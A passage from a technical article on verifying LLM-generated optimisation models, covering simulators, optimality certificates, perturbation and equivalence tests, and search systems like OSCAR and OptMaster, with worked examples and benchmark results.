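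Some mutants survive because the altered rule has no effect on the best plan. A constraint is binding if the best plan is exactly at its limit. Suppose d of the m constraints are binding, and altering any of those d makes the best plan infeasible. If a mutant alters one constraint at random, tests that check the best plan will kill it with a probability of at least d/m. The fruit delivery has five constraints: the order for 100 crates, the two warehouse limits, and the two rules against negative quantities. Only the order and A's limit are binding, so the probability is at least 2/5, or 40%. A mutant that lowered B's limit from 60 to 50 would survive, because the best plan takes only 30 crates from B.

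Simulators are easier to test in this respect because a tester can give them any decision, including one on B's limit, whereas a solver program returns only the best decision it finds. Mutation testing could therefore show which rules a set of labelled examples fails to cover. Bu and colleagues' procedure does not include mutation testing, but adding it would require only extra runs of ordinary code.

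The six fruit plans in the first table show how this would work. The plan of 50 crates from each warehouse kills a mutant that requires more than 100 crates instead of at least 100, because the mutant rejects a plan that delivers exactly 100. A mutant that requires B to send fewer than 60 crates, instead of at most 60, survives because none of the six plans takes exactly 60 from B. Adding a plan of 50 crates from A and 60 from B, labelled feasible, would kill it. A mutant that drops the order for 100 crates also survives, because the only plan that delivers too few also breaks B's limit. Adding a plan of 50 from A and 49 from B, labelled infeasible, would kill that one.

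## Why a feasible answer may still not be the best one

Even a perfect simulator can accept a plan that costs more than necessary, because it does not search for a cheaper one. How much this matters depends on the kind of mistake in the formulation.

### Missing rules and rules that are too strict

Suppose the simulator is correct and the formulation's only mistake is a missing constraint. The simulator rejects the solver's decision if it breaks that constraint. A decision that passes is optimal for the real problem, because it is the best in a set that includes every decision the real problem allows.

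An over-restricted formulation may exclude the best decision, but the simulator always accepts the solver's answer because it is feasible and its cost is correct.

The benchmark problem about products X and Y shows how this happens. A unit of X costs $5,000 to make and a unit of Y costs $3,000. With x and y as the numbers of units, both whole and non-negative, the problem is to minimise 5000x + 3000y subject to

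x + y ≤ 1000, 3x + 2y ≥ 2000 and |x − y| ≥ 150.

The last constraint follows the reading of Song and colleagues, in which either product may have the larger quantity. The benchmark's reference answer instead assumes x − y ≥ 150, which leads to 460 units of X and 310 of Y. A simulator with the correct rules would compute these figures for that plan and for a cheaper one:

| Check | 460 of X, 310 of Y | 0 of X, 1,000 of Y |
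|---|---|---|
| x + y, at most 1,000 | 770 | 1,000 |
| 3x + 2y, at least 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Difference, at least 150 | 150 | 1,000 |
| Cost | $3,230,000 | $3,000,000 |

Both plans pass the simulator's checks, but the solver can't return the cheaper one because the formulation excludes it. The company would spend an extra $230,000 on a plan labelled "optimal".

NEMO's repair loop cannot correct this kind of mistake. When the simulator reports a broken rule, the agent adds or tightens a constraint. The simulator cannot detect that a constraint is already too tight, so if a repair goes too far, the next answer will still pass.

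Zhang and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they compared whole sets of feasible decisions. They made small changes to formulations and used a logic solver to find out which changes altered the problem. They also considered a one-way test, which looks for a decision that the changed version allows and the original forbids. The test detected all 2,619 altered formulations with a dropped constraint and none of the 2,330 with a tightened limit.

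Extra constraints also seem to be common in generated code. Zhang and colleagues compared 951 pairs of written mathematics and code in detail. The code lacked a constraint from the mathematics in 415 pairs and had an additional one in 546, with some pairs having both problems. These figures are only a rough guide to how often formulations are too strict, because the outputs came from Qwen2.5 models and an additional constraint may be correct if the mathematics wrongly left it out.

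### When the solver returns no decision

If the solver reports "infeasible", it returns no decision for the simulator to check. The simulator could confirm the report only by testing every possible decision, but a single feasible decision is enough to refute it. If the charity in the food problem already knows a plan that works, however expensive, the simulator can accept that plan, which shows that the formulation is too strict.

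A solver can support a report of "infeasible" with a short proof. Two of NEMO's candidate extractions for the food problem required every region to finish with exactly the food it needed. Each region then has an equation:

shipments out − shipments in = starting stock − need

Adding the six equations gives zero on the left, because every shipment leaves one region and enters another, and 1,115 − 1,080 = 35 on the right. Therefore, no plan can satisfy all six equations.

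This proof is correct, but it concerns the wrong rules. It also gives little guidance for a repair, because all six equations are part of the conflict and removing any one of them would resolve it by letting the corresponding region keep the spare 35 tons.

Real business problems are almost never unbounded, so when a solver reports "unbounded", the formulation is usually missing a constraint. Lian and colleagues' ReLoop finds the variables that can grow without limit and gives their names to the language model for the repair. A simulator could also help by testing a decision in which those variables are very large and reporting which rules the decision breaks.

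Sometimes a program reports an unbounded result as if it were an ordinary answer. Song and colleagues found an example in IndustryOR, in a problem about spending $10,000 on advertisements across three platforms. The reference answer gives 4.08 × 10³⁵ viewers and contains two sets of variables, one with zero advertisements on every platform and one with 10³⁰ on each. The formulation probably applied the limits to one set and counted viewers with the other. A simulator would reject both sets, since zero advertisements reach nobody and 10³⁰ would exceed the budget.

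### Proving that no better decision exists

A solver can often supply evidence that its decision is optimal, called an optimality certificate, which ordinary code can check.

The advertising problem has a very short proof of optimality. An advertisement on the platform Z-tube costs $1,000 and reaches 400,000 viewers, or 400 per dollar. The other two platforms reach 25 and 30 viewers per dollar. No plan can do better than 400 per dollar, so $10,000 can reach at most 4,000,000 viewers. Ten advertisements on Z-tube reach exactly that many and satisfy the other rules, which proves that this plan is optimal without listing the alternatives.

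For the food problem, the certificate is a list of prices, one for a ton of food in each region:

| Region | Price per ton | Starting stock | Value at start | Need | Value of need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 42 | 1,386 | 74 | 2,442 |
| 2 | 17 | 32 | 544 | 476 | 8,092 |
| 3 | 0 | 398 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 224 | 2,240 | 235 | 2,350 |
| 5 | 18 | 210 | 3,780 | 221 | 3,978 |
| 6 | 6 | 209 | 1,254 | 72 | 432 |
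| Total | | 1,115 | 9,204 | 1,080 | 17,294 |

The proof has four steps:

1. Moving a ton from region i to region j changes the total value of the food by price(j) − price(i). On all 30 routes, this is no more than the transport cost. From Region 6 to Region 2, for example, the value rises by 17 − 6 = 11, and transport costs 11. From Region 3 to Region 2, it rises by 17, and transport costs 39.
2. The transport bill for a whole plan is therefore at least as large as the increase in the total value of the food.
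3. A feasible plan leaves every region with at least what it needs. No price is negative, so the food must be worth at least 17,294 at the end. It is worth 9,204 at the start, so its value must rise by at least 8,090.
4. Every feasible plan therefore costs at least 8,090. NEMO's plan costs exactly 8,090, so it is optimal.

The lower bound is valid if the prices satisfy the condition in step 1 and none is negative, so the person checking the proof does not need to trust whoever chose the prices. Here, each region's price is the lowest cost of bringing it a ton of food from Region 3, which has food to spare. For Region 1, the cheapest route goes through Regions 6 and 4 and costs 6 + 4 + 23 = 33.

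Solvers for problems like this normally compute such prices, called dual values, as they work. NEMO's format for the optimiser's results has no place for them, but adding one would be easy. Ordinary code could then check the certificate with 30 subtractions and a few sums.

The same method works for any linear problem, meaning one whose objective and constraints only add up multiples of the variables. Suppose the problem is to minimise c·x subject to Ax ≥ b and x ≥ 0, where each row of A and b gives one constraint. The certificate is a list y of non-negative multipliers, one for each constraint, such that Aᵀy ≤ c. This condition means that the weighted sum of the constraints never gives a variable a larger coefficient than the objective does. For every feasible x,

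c·x ≥ y·(Ax) ≥ y·b

The number y·b is therefore a lower bound on the cost. By the strong duality theorem, if the variables can take fractional values and the problem has an optimal decision, some choice of y makes this bound equal to the optimal cost. A certificate then needs only one number per constraint.

### Why whole numbers need longer proofs

The theorem does not apply when variables must be whole numbers. Suppose the shop needs to collect 100 crates with trucks that each carry 40 crates and cost $50. If n is the number of trucks, the constraint is 40n ≥ 100. Multiplying it by 1.25 gives 50n ≥ 125, so the cost is at least $125. That would be the exact cost if the shop could hire two and a half trucks, but it has to hire three, for $150. No other multiplier gives a valid bound above $125.

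Since n is a whole number and must be at least 2.5, a final step completes the proof by rounding the bound up to 3. But a problem with many variables may need a huge number of such steps. A solver often has to divide the problem into cases, such as "the warehouse opens" and "the warehouse stays closed", and find a bound for each. Fifty yes-or-no choices have about 10¹⁵ combinations. The solver can usually rule out large groups at once, but the proof must cover every combination. Most complexity theorists believe that some integer problems have no short proofs of optimality.

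*ModelEquivBench* (Zhu and Xu, 2026) excludes multiplier-based certificates for problems with whole-number variables, because the bound may not equal the true optimum. This is stricter than necessary, since the bound is still valid for whole numbers and is sometimes exact, as in the problem about products X and Y.

An algorithm that returns checkable evidence with its answer is a certifying algorithm. For an integer problem, this evidence can take the form of a proof log, which records the steps the solver used to rule out better answers. VIPR, a format that Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy introduced in 2017, stores the log as a list of inequalities. Each line must follow from earlier ones by a simple operation, such as adding multiples of them, rounding, or combining two cases that cover every possibility. For the trucks, the main lines would be:

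| Inequality | Reason |
|---|---|
| 40n ≥ 100 | Constraint in the formulation |
| n ≥ 2.5 | Divide by 40 |
| n ≥ 3 | Round up, because n is whole |
| 50n ≥ 150 | Multiply by 50 |

VeriPB, a checker for proofs about yes-or-no variables, can also verify some of the shortcuts that solvers take. If two plans differ only in which of two identical vans takes which route, for instance, a solver can ignore one of the plans. In 2022, Bogaerts and colleagues developed rules for checking this kind of reasoning, and in 2024, Hoen and colleagues applied proof logging to the simplifications that solvers make before searching.

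A checker is much simpler than a solver, but it has to read the whole log. If a solver examines a million cases and the bound for each uses 1,000 multipliers, the log contains a billion numbers and takes up several gigabytes. Many logs are far smaller, because most multipliers are zero and the solver needs fewer cases. Even so, checking that a plan is optimal can take far longer than running it through the simulator.

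### What a certificate depends on

Like the solver's own guarantee, a certificate covers only the formulation. The costly plan for products X and Y has a perfectly valid certificate. Multiplying 3x + 2y ≥ 2000 by 1,600, multiplying x − y ≥ 150 by 200 and adding the results gives

5000x + 3000y ≥ 3,200,000 + 30,000 = 3,230,000.

With the correct rule, multiplying 3x + 2y ≥ 2000 by 1,500 gives 4500x + 3000y ≥ 3,000,000. Since x cannot be negative, the cost 5000x + 3000y is also at least $3,000,000. Neither proof contains a mathematical mistake, but the higher bound relies on x − y ≥ 150, which is not a rule of the real problem.

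The certificate can still help a person find the mistake, because it shows which constraints the bound depends on. The proof of the $3,230,000 bound doesn't use the limit of 1,000 units in total. If the two constraints in the proof were real rules and the objective was right, no feasible plan could cost less, even if the other constraints contained mistakes. A reviewer with little time should start with those two.

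OSCAR uses known feasible decisions to test its simulator, but they can also test the formulation. If the company has labelled the plan of 300 units of X and 600 of Y feasible, the constraint x − y ≥ 150 must be wrong, because 300 − 600 is −300. The plan reveals the mistake even though it costs $3,300,000, more than the solver's plan. Li and Hai describe VRPCoder, a vehicle-routing system that tests generated programs with feasible routes and with routes that break exactly one rule. If no suitable example is available, a system can keep searching for a cheaper decision that the simulator accepts.

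### Changing the data and solving again

A mistake may have no effect with one set of numbers and a large effect with another. In the factory problem that Zadorojniy and colleagues use, allowing 7 hours of inspection instead of 8 lowers the best profit. But if gearbox housings earned $140 each and brackets $60, the best plan under either limit would be to make five housings and no brackets.

Lian and colleagues' ReLoop uses this idea to look for missing constraints and missing parts of the objective. A language model lists the constraints and costs in the description. For each one, ReLoop changes the related number drastically and solves the problem again. For example, it multiplies capacities by 0.001, demands by 100 and costs by 0.001. If the optimal value changes by less than 5%, ReLoop treats the constraint or cost as probably missing and asks for a repair. It records a change of 5–30%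 as uncertain. If the value changes by more than 30%, or the problem becomes infeasible, it treats the constraint or cost as present.

For the fruit delivery, the test would give these results:

| Formulation | Changed number | Result of solving again | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | A's limit, from 70 to 0.07 | Infeasible | Present |
| A's limit left out | A's limit, from 70 to 0.07 | Still $400 | Probably missing |
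| B's limit left out | B's limit, from 60 to 0.06 | Still $460 | Probably missing |
| A's limit misread as 50 | A's limit, from 50 to 0.05 | Infeasible | Present |

The test detects the missing limit on B, which the simulator cannot detect because the plan is still optimal without that limit. But the test does not detect that A's limit is too low, because it checks only whether the limit has an effect.

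ReLoop would not distinguish between the two readings in the problem about X and Y either. If it classified the required difference of 150 as a demand, it would raise the number to 15,000, and both formulations would become infeasible and pass. If it classified the difference as neither a capacity nor a demand, it would multiply the number by 0.01. The optimal cost would then fall by 0.9% under the misreading and stay the same under the correct reading, so ReLoop would give both a warning.

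Even if that warning led to the right repair, ReLoop would undo it, because it cancels any repair that changes the objective value by more than 4%, and the correct cost here is 7.1% lower. This safeguard prevents some harmful repairs, but it also blocks repairs to the mistakes that affect the objective value most.

Lian and colleagues found that adding the perturbation tests to the rest of ReLoop raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on 203 MAMO-ComplexLP problems from 75.4% to 79.8%, correcting 11 answers and making 2 wrong. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 60.6% to 62.6%. On the 190 retail problems, the tests did not improve either model's accuracy under the strict standard. Lian and colleagues attribute this to formulations that had the wrong overall structure but still responded plausibly when the numbers changed.

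The method can also raise false alarms. If warehouse A could send 200 crates, the cheapest plan would take all 100 from A. Reducing B's limit would then have no effect, and the method would flag a correct formulation. Li and Hai prove that any threshold above zero will flag some correct formulations, while a threshold of zero flags nothing. Their reimplementation of ReLoop's test flagged 54.9% of 326 correct formulations.

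Zhang and colleagues reported a very different result when they used ReLoop themselves. It flagged only 0.4% of the cases in which the mathematics and the code matched, but also only 9.5% of those in which they differed. The two studies used different problems and test setups, so neither gives a general rate of false alarms.

One case ReLoop missed was a problem about making boats, planes, trains and trucks from wood and steel. The written mathematics required at least as many planes as boats, but the code required at least as many boats as planes. The best plan under either rule was to make 89 trains and nothing else, for a profit of 623. ReLoop marked the program as verified with full confidence. If each plane earned 20 instead of 10, the best profit would be 887 under the written rule and 687 under the rule in the code.

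Li and Hai replace the thresholds with tests derived from optimisation theory. For example, a larger capacity can never make the best result worse, and a larger requirement can never make it better. Their tests flagged none of the 326 correct formulations. Using only information available in practice, the tests detected 49.6% of reversed constraints but none of the omitted ones. They are therefore a useful complement to a simulator, which can detect an omitted rule whenever the proposed decision breaks it.

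Another of their tests swaps all the data for two similar items. If the rules treat products X and Y alike, swapping their costs and other numbers should not change the minimum cost. Under the misreading, the swap lowers it from $3,230,000 to $3,000,000, which would reveal the mistake. But Li and Hai's system would skip this test, because it decides whether two items are interchangeable by looking at the generated formulation, where the misreading has produced a constraint, x − y ≥ 150, that treats X and Y differently.

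### Comparing the formulation with a trusted one

If a trusted formulation already exists, a system can compare the new one with it directly. Zhu and Xu's ModelEquivBench does this for linear problems, including some with whole-number variables. It first checks that the generated code produces a readable formulation and that its variables can be matched to the reference's. It then tests separately whether the two formulations allow the same decisions, rank them in the same order, and have the same optimal value and the same optimal decisions.

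To compare the feasible decisions, it checks whether the new formulation or the reference allows any that the other forbids. Suppose the new formulation for the fruit delivery limits A to 50 crates and the reference limits it to 70. Any quantity up to 50 is also within 70, so the new formulation allows nothing that the reference forbids. But the reference allows a plan of 70 crates from A and 30 from B, which the new formulation forbids. Together, these facts prove that the new formulation is too strict.

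For longer constraints, the evidence is a set of multipliers like those in an optimality certificate. A separate program checks this evidence with exact fractions, so rounding cannot affect the result. ModelEquivBench also stores the evidence so that others can repeat the check without rerunning the language model.

Zhu and Xu gave three models 173 problems, each in two wordings, and allowed one attempt at each of the 346 tasks:

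| Outcome | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable formulation | 334 | 156 | 196 |
| Variables matched with the reference | 277 | 130 | 164 |
| Feasible decisions proved the same | 108 | 41 | 84 |
| Feasible decisions proved different | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Optimal value proved the same | 107 | 36 | 79 |
| Optimal value proved different | 42 | 31 | 22 |

In 49, 35 and 25 cases respectively, the code produced a readable formulation that provably differed from the reference. An evaluation that checked only whether the code ran would have counted all of these as successes. All 731 pieces of evidence passed the separate check.

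The true number of differences is probably higher, because many comparisons were inconclusive. For GPT-5.4, ModelEquivBench matched the variables in 277 cases but could compare the feasible decisions in only 114. In some cases it could not find a suitable match between the variables or reached its 120-second limit.

The method also works only when there is a reference to compare against. A company could use it to check a new version of a formulation it already trusts, but a new problem usually has no reference. The reference can also be wrong. If the ModelEquivBench reference for products X and Y contained the misreading x − y ≥ 150, the method could certify a generated formulation with the same error as equivalent.

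## Using the simulator to search for better answers

A simulator can show which of two decisions is better, though it cannot show that no better decision exists. In OSCAR, Bu and colleagues use such comparisons to keep searching for improvements after the first feasible decision, whereas NEMO stops at the first answer that passes.

### A common measure for different formulations

The costs that different solver programs report are not comparable, because each program calculates them from its own formulation. Suppose four programs propose plans for the fruit delivery:

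| Formulation | Decision | Cost from the solver program | Result from the simulator | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 from A, 30 from B | $460 | Feasible, $460 | 1 |
| A's limit misread as 50 | 50 from A, 50 from B | $500 | Feasible, $500 | 2 |
| Prices swapped | 40 from A, 60 from B | $480 | Feasible, $520 | 3 |
| A's limit left out | 100 from A, 0 from B | $400 | Infeasible | 4 |

A system that compared the reported costs would choose the infeasible $400 plan. The simulator applies the same rules and prices to all four plans, so it ranks the $460 plan first.

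OSCAR ranks every feasible decision above every infeasible one. It orders feasible decisions by the objective value the simulator computes, and infeasible ones by the number of rules they break. A program that returns no decision ranks last. Counting broken rules is a crude measure. Shipping no fruit breaks only one rule, so it ranks above a plan for 71 crates from A and 61 from B, which exceeds two limits by one crate each. This matters only early in the search, because any feasible plan outranks both.

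OSCAR keeps an incumbent, the formulation that produced the highest-ranked decision so far. A new formulation replaces the incumbent only if its decision ranks strictly higher. The simulator stays fixed throughout, so the same standard applies to every formulation.

### Review and revision

The stronger of OSCAR's two language models writes the first formulation. In each later round, the Reviewer reads the problem, the current formulation and the simulator's report, then writes advice. The Coder uses this advice to write a new formulation and solver program. If the program crashes, a cheap model repairs it. The solver then produces a decision, and the simulator compares it with the incumbent's decision.

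The simulator's report is most useful while the decision is infeasible, because it lists the broken rules. If the formulation wrongly limits A to 50 crates, the report shows only that the plan is feasible and costs $500, so the Reviewer has to find the error by comparing the code with the description. This may partly explain why, on the hardest problem in the experiments, the models often got stuck on formulations that were feasible but not optimal.

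After an unsuccessful revision, the next round normally continues from the new draft, since a repair may take more than one step. But when a stronger Coder takes over, OSCAR discards the failed drafts and returns to the incumbent. Bu and colleagues chose this rule after a preliminary test with 50 trials of each approach. The stronger model reached the optimum 23 times when it wrote its own formulation and 19 times when it refined one by the weaker model. That difference could be due to chance, but refining the weaker model's work also used more tokens.

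### Which models to call, and when to stop

The experiments used two small models, Qwen3.5-Flash and the stronger, more expensive Qwen3.6-Flash. OSCAR tries them in this order:

| Step | Reviewer | Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen3.5-Flash | Qwen3.5-Flash |
| 2 | Qwen3.6-Flash | Qwen3.5-Flash |
| 3 | Qwen3.5-Flash | Qwen3.6-Flash |
| 4 | Qwen3.6-Flash | Qwen3.6-Flash |

OSCAR upgrades the Reviewer before the Coder because the Coder writes a whole program and so uses more tokens. In preliminary tests, a Coder call cost about $0.013 and a Reviewer call $0.007. Whenever a round improves on the best solution so far, OSCAR returns to step 1.

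A simple example shows why it makes sense to start with cheap models. Suppose an attempt costs 1 cent with a cheap model and 3 cents with a strong one. If the next improvement is easy to find, they succeed 40% and 60% of the time. If it is hard, they succeed 2% and 30% of the time. At first, the two cases are equally likely. Dividing the cost of an attempt by its chance of success shows which model is better value:

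| Failed cheap attempts | Chance that the improvement is hard | Cheap model, cents per success | Strong model, cents per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 62% | 6.1 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 73% | 8.1 | 7.9 |

Each failure makes it more likely that the improvement is hard to find, and the strong model is much better value for hard improvements. In this example, the system should switch to the strong model after two failures.

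Bu and colleagues prove that in a setting like this one, with two choices and known probabilities, some optimal plan starts with the cheap choice and never returns to it after switching. The proof requires conditions on costs and success rates that this example meets. For cases with more choices and unknown difficulty, they construct a schedule that also moves only from cheaper to more expensive choices. Its expected loss, which combines the money spent with a penalty for missing an improvement, is at most a fixed multiple of the loss of an ideal controller that knows the difficulty in advance. That multiple is about 5.2 at best, and it grows if the models' relative strengths differ between easy and hard cases. In the experiments, Bu and colleagues set the number of attempts by hand instead of using this schedule, so the guarantee supports the general order of the models more than the particular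 settings.

If the incumbent is feasible, OSCAR stops once every pair of models has used its attempts without finding an improvement. This doesn't prove that the incumbent is optimal, since the models may have missed a better formulation.

If the incumbent is infeasible, a better decision exists unless the problem has no feasible decision. OSCAR therefore repeats step 4 until it finds an improvement, going back to the incumbent after every three failures. If the simulator wrongly rejected every decision, the search would continue until it reached an external limit on time or spending. No run in the experiments reached such a limit.

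### Accuracy and cost on five problems

Bu and colleagues tested OSCAR on five FrontierOR problems, using the smallest instance of each. They ran every setting 100 times per problem. The benchmark's checker, which is separate from OSCAR's simulator, then tested whether each run's final decision was feasible and matched the reference optimum.

| Problem | Qwen3.5-Flash, one attempt | Qwen3.6-Flash, one attempt | OSCAR | OSCAR's cost per run |
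|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 7% | 18% | 95% | $0.28 |
| Graph | 77% | 89% | 100% | $0.05 |
| Packing | 7% | 12% | 97% | $0.27 |
| Scheduling | 4% | 35% | 95% | $0.24 |
| Quadratic | 49% | 84% | 100% | $0.13 |
| Average | 29% | 48% | 97% | $0.19 |

These are large improvements, especially on packing, where the better model was right only 12% of the time in a single attempt. The costs include building the simulator but not the human work of preparing the data and labelled examples.

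For four of the problems, each pair of models had one attempt at each improvement. On routing, accuracy with this setting was only 72%. Bu and colleagues then allowed three attempts for each pair with the stronger Coder, which raised accuracy to 95% and added $0.11 to the cost. They knew to try this because they could compare the answers with the reference optimum. A firm with a new problem would have no reference optimum and might have kept the cheaper setting.

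### Drawing new formulations instead of revising old ones

A simpler search asks a model for one new formulation after another, without a Reviewer, and keeps the best decision that the simulator accepts. Bu and colleagues estimated how well this resampling would work from their 100 single attempts per model and problem. Their resampler stops after k consecutive drafts without an improvement. The table gives the smallest k that comes within 1% of OSCAR's accuracy, with the cost per run:

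| Problem | OSCAR | Resampling with Qwen3.5-Flash | Resampling with Qwen3.6-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | $0.28 | k = 27, $0.53 | k = 10, $0.58 |
| Graph | $0.05 | k = 3, $0.03 | k = 3, $0.04 |
| Packing | $0.27 | k = 39, $0.55 | k = 24, $0.66 |
| Scheduling | $0.24 | k = 50, $0.80 | k = 6, $0.39 |
| Quadratic | $0.13 | k = 7, $0.14 | k = 3, $0.12 |

Resampling costs 0.7 to 3.3 times as much as OSCAR. It costs about the same or less on the graph and quadratic problems, where a single attempt often succeeds, and more on the other three. Resampling with Qwen3.6-Flash costs about $0.36 per run on average.

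Most of OSCAR's gain in accuracy seems to come from making several attempts and using the simulator to choose between them. The Reviewer and the escalation mainly save money on hard problems. The comparison slightly favours resampling, because Bu and colleagues chose k for each problem after seeing which value was large enough.

### Coding agents without a simulator

Bu and colleagues also gave the five problems to two of the strongest coding agents, Codex (running GPT-6 Astra) and Claude Code (running Fable 5.1). The agents had only each problem's description and data, without OSCAR's simulator, the labelled examples or the benchmark's checker. Each agent ran five times on each problem and found the optimum in all 25 of its runs.

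For problems like these, a firm could get the right answer from a coding agent without preparing a simulator, though each run would cost more. Codex cost $0.60 on average and Claude Code $1.13, which are 3.1 and 5.8 times OSCAR's cost, but the differences are only 41 and 93 cents. If the labelled examples took an analyst one hour at $50, OSCAR would need about 120 runs to recover that cost compared with Codex, or 54 compared with Claude Code. Confidentiality may be a better reason to choose OSCAR, since a firm can run either of the small models on a single GPU of its own.

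The agents' perfect scores are weaker evidence of how they would do on other problems. An agent that failed in 11% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 25. The runs also covered only five problems, and Bu and colleagues had excluded problems that were too inconsistent to evaluate fairly. Labelled examples would probably help most with the kind of ambiguous description that this screening tended to remove.

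The experiment doesn't separate the value of a stronger model from the value of a check, because no frontier agent had access to a certified simulator. The researchers could recognise the correct answers only because they had the benchmark's checker and reference solutions, which a firm with a new problem would not have.

Agents do much worse on tasks closer to commercial practice. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) contains 31 tasks built from paid projects in ten industries. The agent starts with the client's brief and data, and can ask a simulated client for missing facts. Eleven recent models, not including GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.1, produced feasible answers in 45% to 88% of runs, all using Claude Code. The feasible answers had objective values that were on average 97% to 101% as good as those of expert solutions the clients had accepted.

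The agents' main weakness was therefore breaking rules, which a good simulator can detect. But a simulator based only on the client's first brief could not check a rule that the client had not yet mentioned. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 107 complete planning tasks, also lists missing business rules among the causes of many failures.

There is some evidence that extra checks help a coding agent on such tasks. *VERAS* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave a coding agent programs that check its decisions, a separate agent that looks for missed rules, and a filter that rejects revisions if they break more of the checked rules. With GPT-5.4, this system passed 46 of ORAgentBench's 107 tasks (43%), compared with 38 (36%) in the published results for Codex with the same model.

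That gain of eight tasks is hard to interpret because Ma and colleagues used the same benchmark while developing their system, did not rerun Codex themselves and did not give the two systems equal computing power. They also tested their system with parts removed on six hard tasks. The full system passed five, the version without the filter passed two, and the version without the separate agent passed none. Six tasks are too few to measure each part's contribution reliably.

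### How searching magnifies the simulator's mistakes

A longer search gives the simulator more opportunities to accept a wrong answer. Suppose 71% of drafts are wrong, as they were on average for Qwen3.5-Flash, and the simulator accepts 5% of the wrong ones. Each draft then has a 0.71 × 0.05 = 3.55% chance of causing a false acceptance. In 27 independent drafts, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0355)²⁷ ≈ 62%.

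How much harm this does depends on how the system chooses among the accepted answers. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a formula for a system that picks one of them at random. If a is the probability that a draft is both correct and accepted, and s is the probability that it is accepted at all, the chance of ending with a correct answer after N drafts is

(a/s)[1 − (1 − s)ᴺ].

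As N grows, accuracy approaches a/s, the share of accepted answers that are correct. If the simulator accepts every correct draft, a is 0.29 and s is 0.29 + 0.0355 = 0.3255, so accuracy levels off at 89%.

OSCAR and the resampler keep the accepted answer with the best objective value, which makes a missing rule in the simulator more harmful than if they chose at random. Suppose the simulator doesn't check A's limit in the fruit delivery, and the search has already found the correct plan for $460. If a later draft also omits the limit, it will propose 100 crates from A for $400, and the simulator will accept this as an improvement. Leaving out a rule can only improve the apparent optimum or leave it unchanged, so OSCAR and the resampler tend to select answers with this kind of mistake.

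The last column of the table shows the extreme case, in which every falsely accepted answer appears better than the correct one. The search then succeeds only if it accepts at least one correct draft and no wrong ones, which happens with probability 0.9645ᴺ − 0.6745ᴺ.

| Drafts | At least one correct draft | At least one false acceptance | Correct result, random choice | Correct result, wrong answers always look better |
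|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 4% | 29% | 29% |
| 7 | 91% | 22% | 83% | 71% |
| 27 | Over 99% | 62% | 89% | 38% |
| 100 | Over 99% | 97% | 89% | 3% |

In the extreme case, accuracy peaks at seven drafts and then falls. Real searches should do better, because some falsely accepted answers will have a worse objective value than the correct one and won't be chosen over it. Iyengar proves a related result for systems that keep the answer with the highest score. In a long search, their accuracy depends on how reliable the check is among the top-scoring answers, so good average reliability can be misleading.

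The calculation also assumes that simulator mistakes are spread evenly across problems. In practice, they are concentrated in the problems whose simulators are missing a rule. Suppose 19 out of 20 simulators are perfect and the other one accepts every wrong draft. The average false acceptance rate is still 5%, but at most one problem in 20 can have any false acceptances, however many drafts the system tries. On that problem, a longer search will probably end with a wrong answer. This is a good reason to test each simulator before the search starts.

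Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found a similar problem in ordinary programming. They drew many programs from each language model, used a benchmark's basic tests to select among them, and graded the selected programs with more thorough tests. Among programs that passed the basic tests, those from weaker models were more likely to be wrong. When wrong programs were penalised, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if attempts were free. More attempts also couldn't bring a weak model level with a strong one if the share of the weak model's passing programs that were correct was below the strong model's accuracy in one attempt.

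In an example from *VERAS*, an agent had to schedule 36 operations, some of which needed the hospital's only robotic scope. Its solver program and its own checks both omitted the rule that two rooms cannot use the scope at once, so the schedule passed the agent's checks but failed the independent evaluation. Searching for cheaper schedules could easily make this worse, because ignoring the rule leaves more ways to fit the operations in.

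Once OSCAR has found the true optimum, any further improvement the simulator certifies must be a mistake. OSCAR still makes another four attempts at its basic setting, or eight at the larger one used for routing. A user can't tell when the search has reached this point, but an unexpectedly large improvement is a good reason to have someone who knows the business inspect the plan.

### OptMaster's search through many attempts

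*OptMaster* (Lin, Gao et al., 2026) also uses generated code to check decisions during a longer search. It records its attempts in a graph, where a new attempt can build on several earlier ones. Suppose one draft for the fruit delivery has the right limits but swapped prices, while another has the right prices but omits A's limit. OptMaster could combine the correct parts of both, whereas OSCAR's Coder works from only one formulation at a time.

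Each attempt in OptMaster includes a solution, a check and a summary of lessons for later attempts. According to Bu and colleagues, a language model interprets the results and decides what to revise or combine, particularly when progress stalls. When the task is to write a formulation, the search ends when it runs out of attempts or a language model judges the formulation correct. The search could therefore end too early if the model has misread the problem. Bu and colleagues compared the two designs but did not run OptMaster on their five problems.

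OptMaster also searches for heuristics, methods that find good decisions without guaranteeing the best one. *Bohrium + SciMaster* (2025) describes what appears to be an earlier version, called OPT-Master. The paper reports that, within hours, OPT-Master found a heuristic for packing 26 circles that outperformed AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs. The heuristic also worked for 32 circles without manual changes.

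Circle packing is well suited to a long search because its rules are short and complete. A checker only has to confirm that every circle is inside the container and that none of the 325 pairs overlap. It is unlikely to omit a rule, so making more attempts adds little risk of accepting an invalid answer. A business problem has more rules, and some may be ambiguous or missing from the description. OptMaster has no procedure for validating its simulator, which is a more serious weakness for these problems.

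## What limits the method on large problems

NEMO's food problem has 30 variables, while the median large instance in *FrontierOR* has about 40,000 variables and 18,000 constraints. A simulator for a problem of that size takes longer to run, needs more carefully chosen tolerances and has more data to misread. For some kinds of problem, it must also solve a second optimisation problem before it can evaluate a decision.

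### Computing time

A program checks a linear constraint by multiplying each coefficient by its variable's value, adding the results and comparing the sum with the limit. It can skip zero coefficients, so the work grows with the number of non-zero ones. Ten million constraints with ten non-zero coefficients each need 100 million multiplications, which take about a second in compiled code and perhaps half a minute in a plain Python loop.

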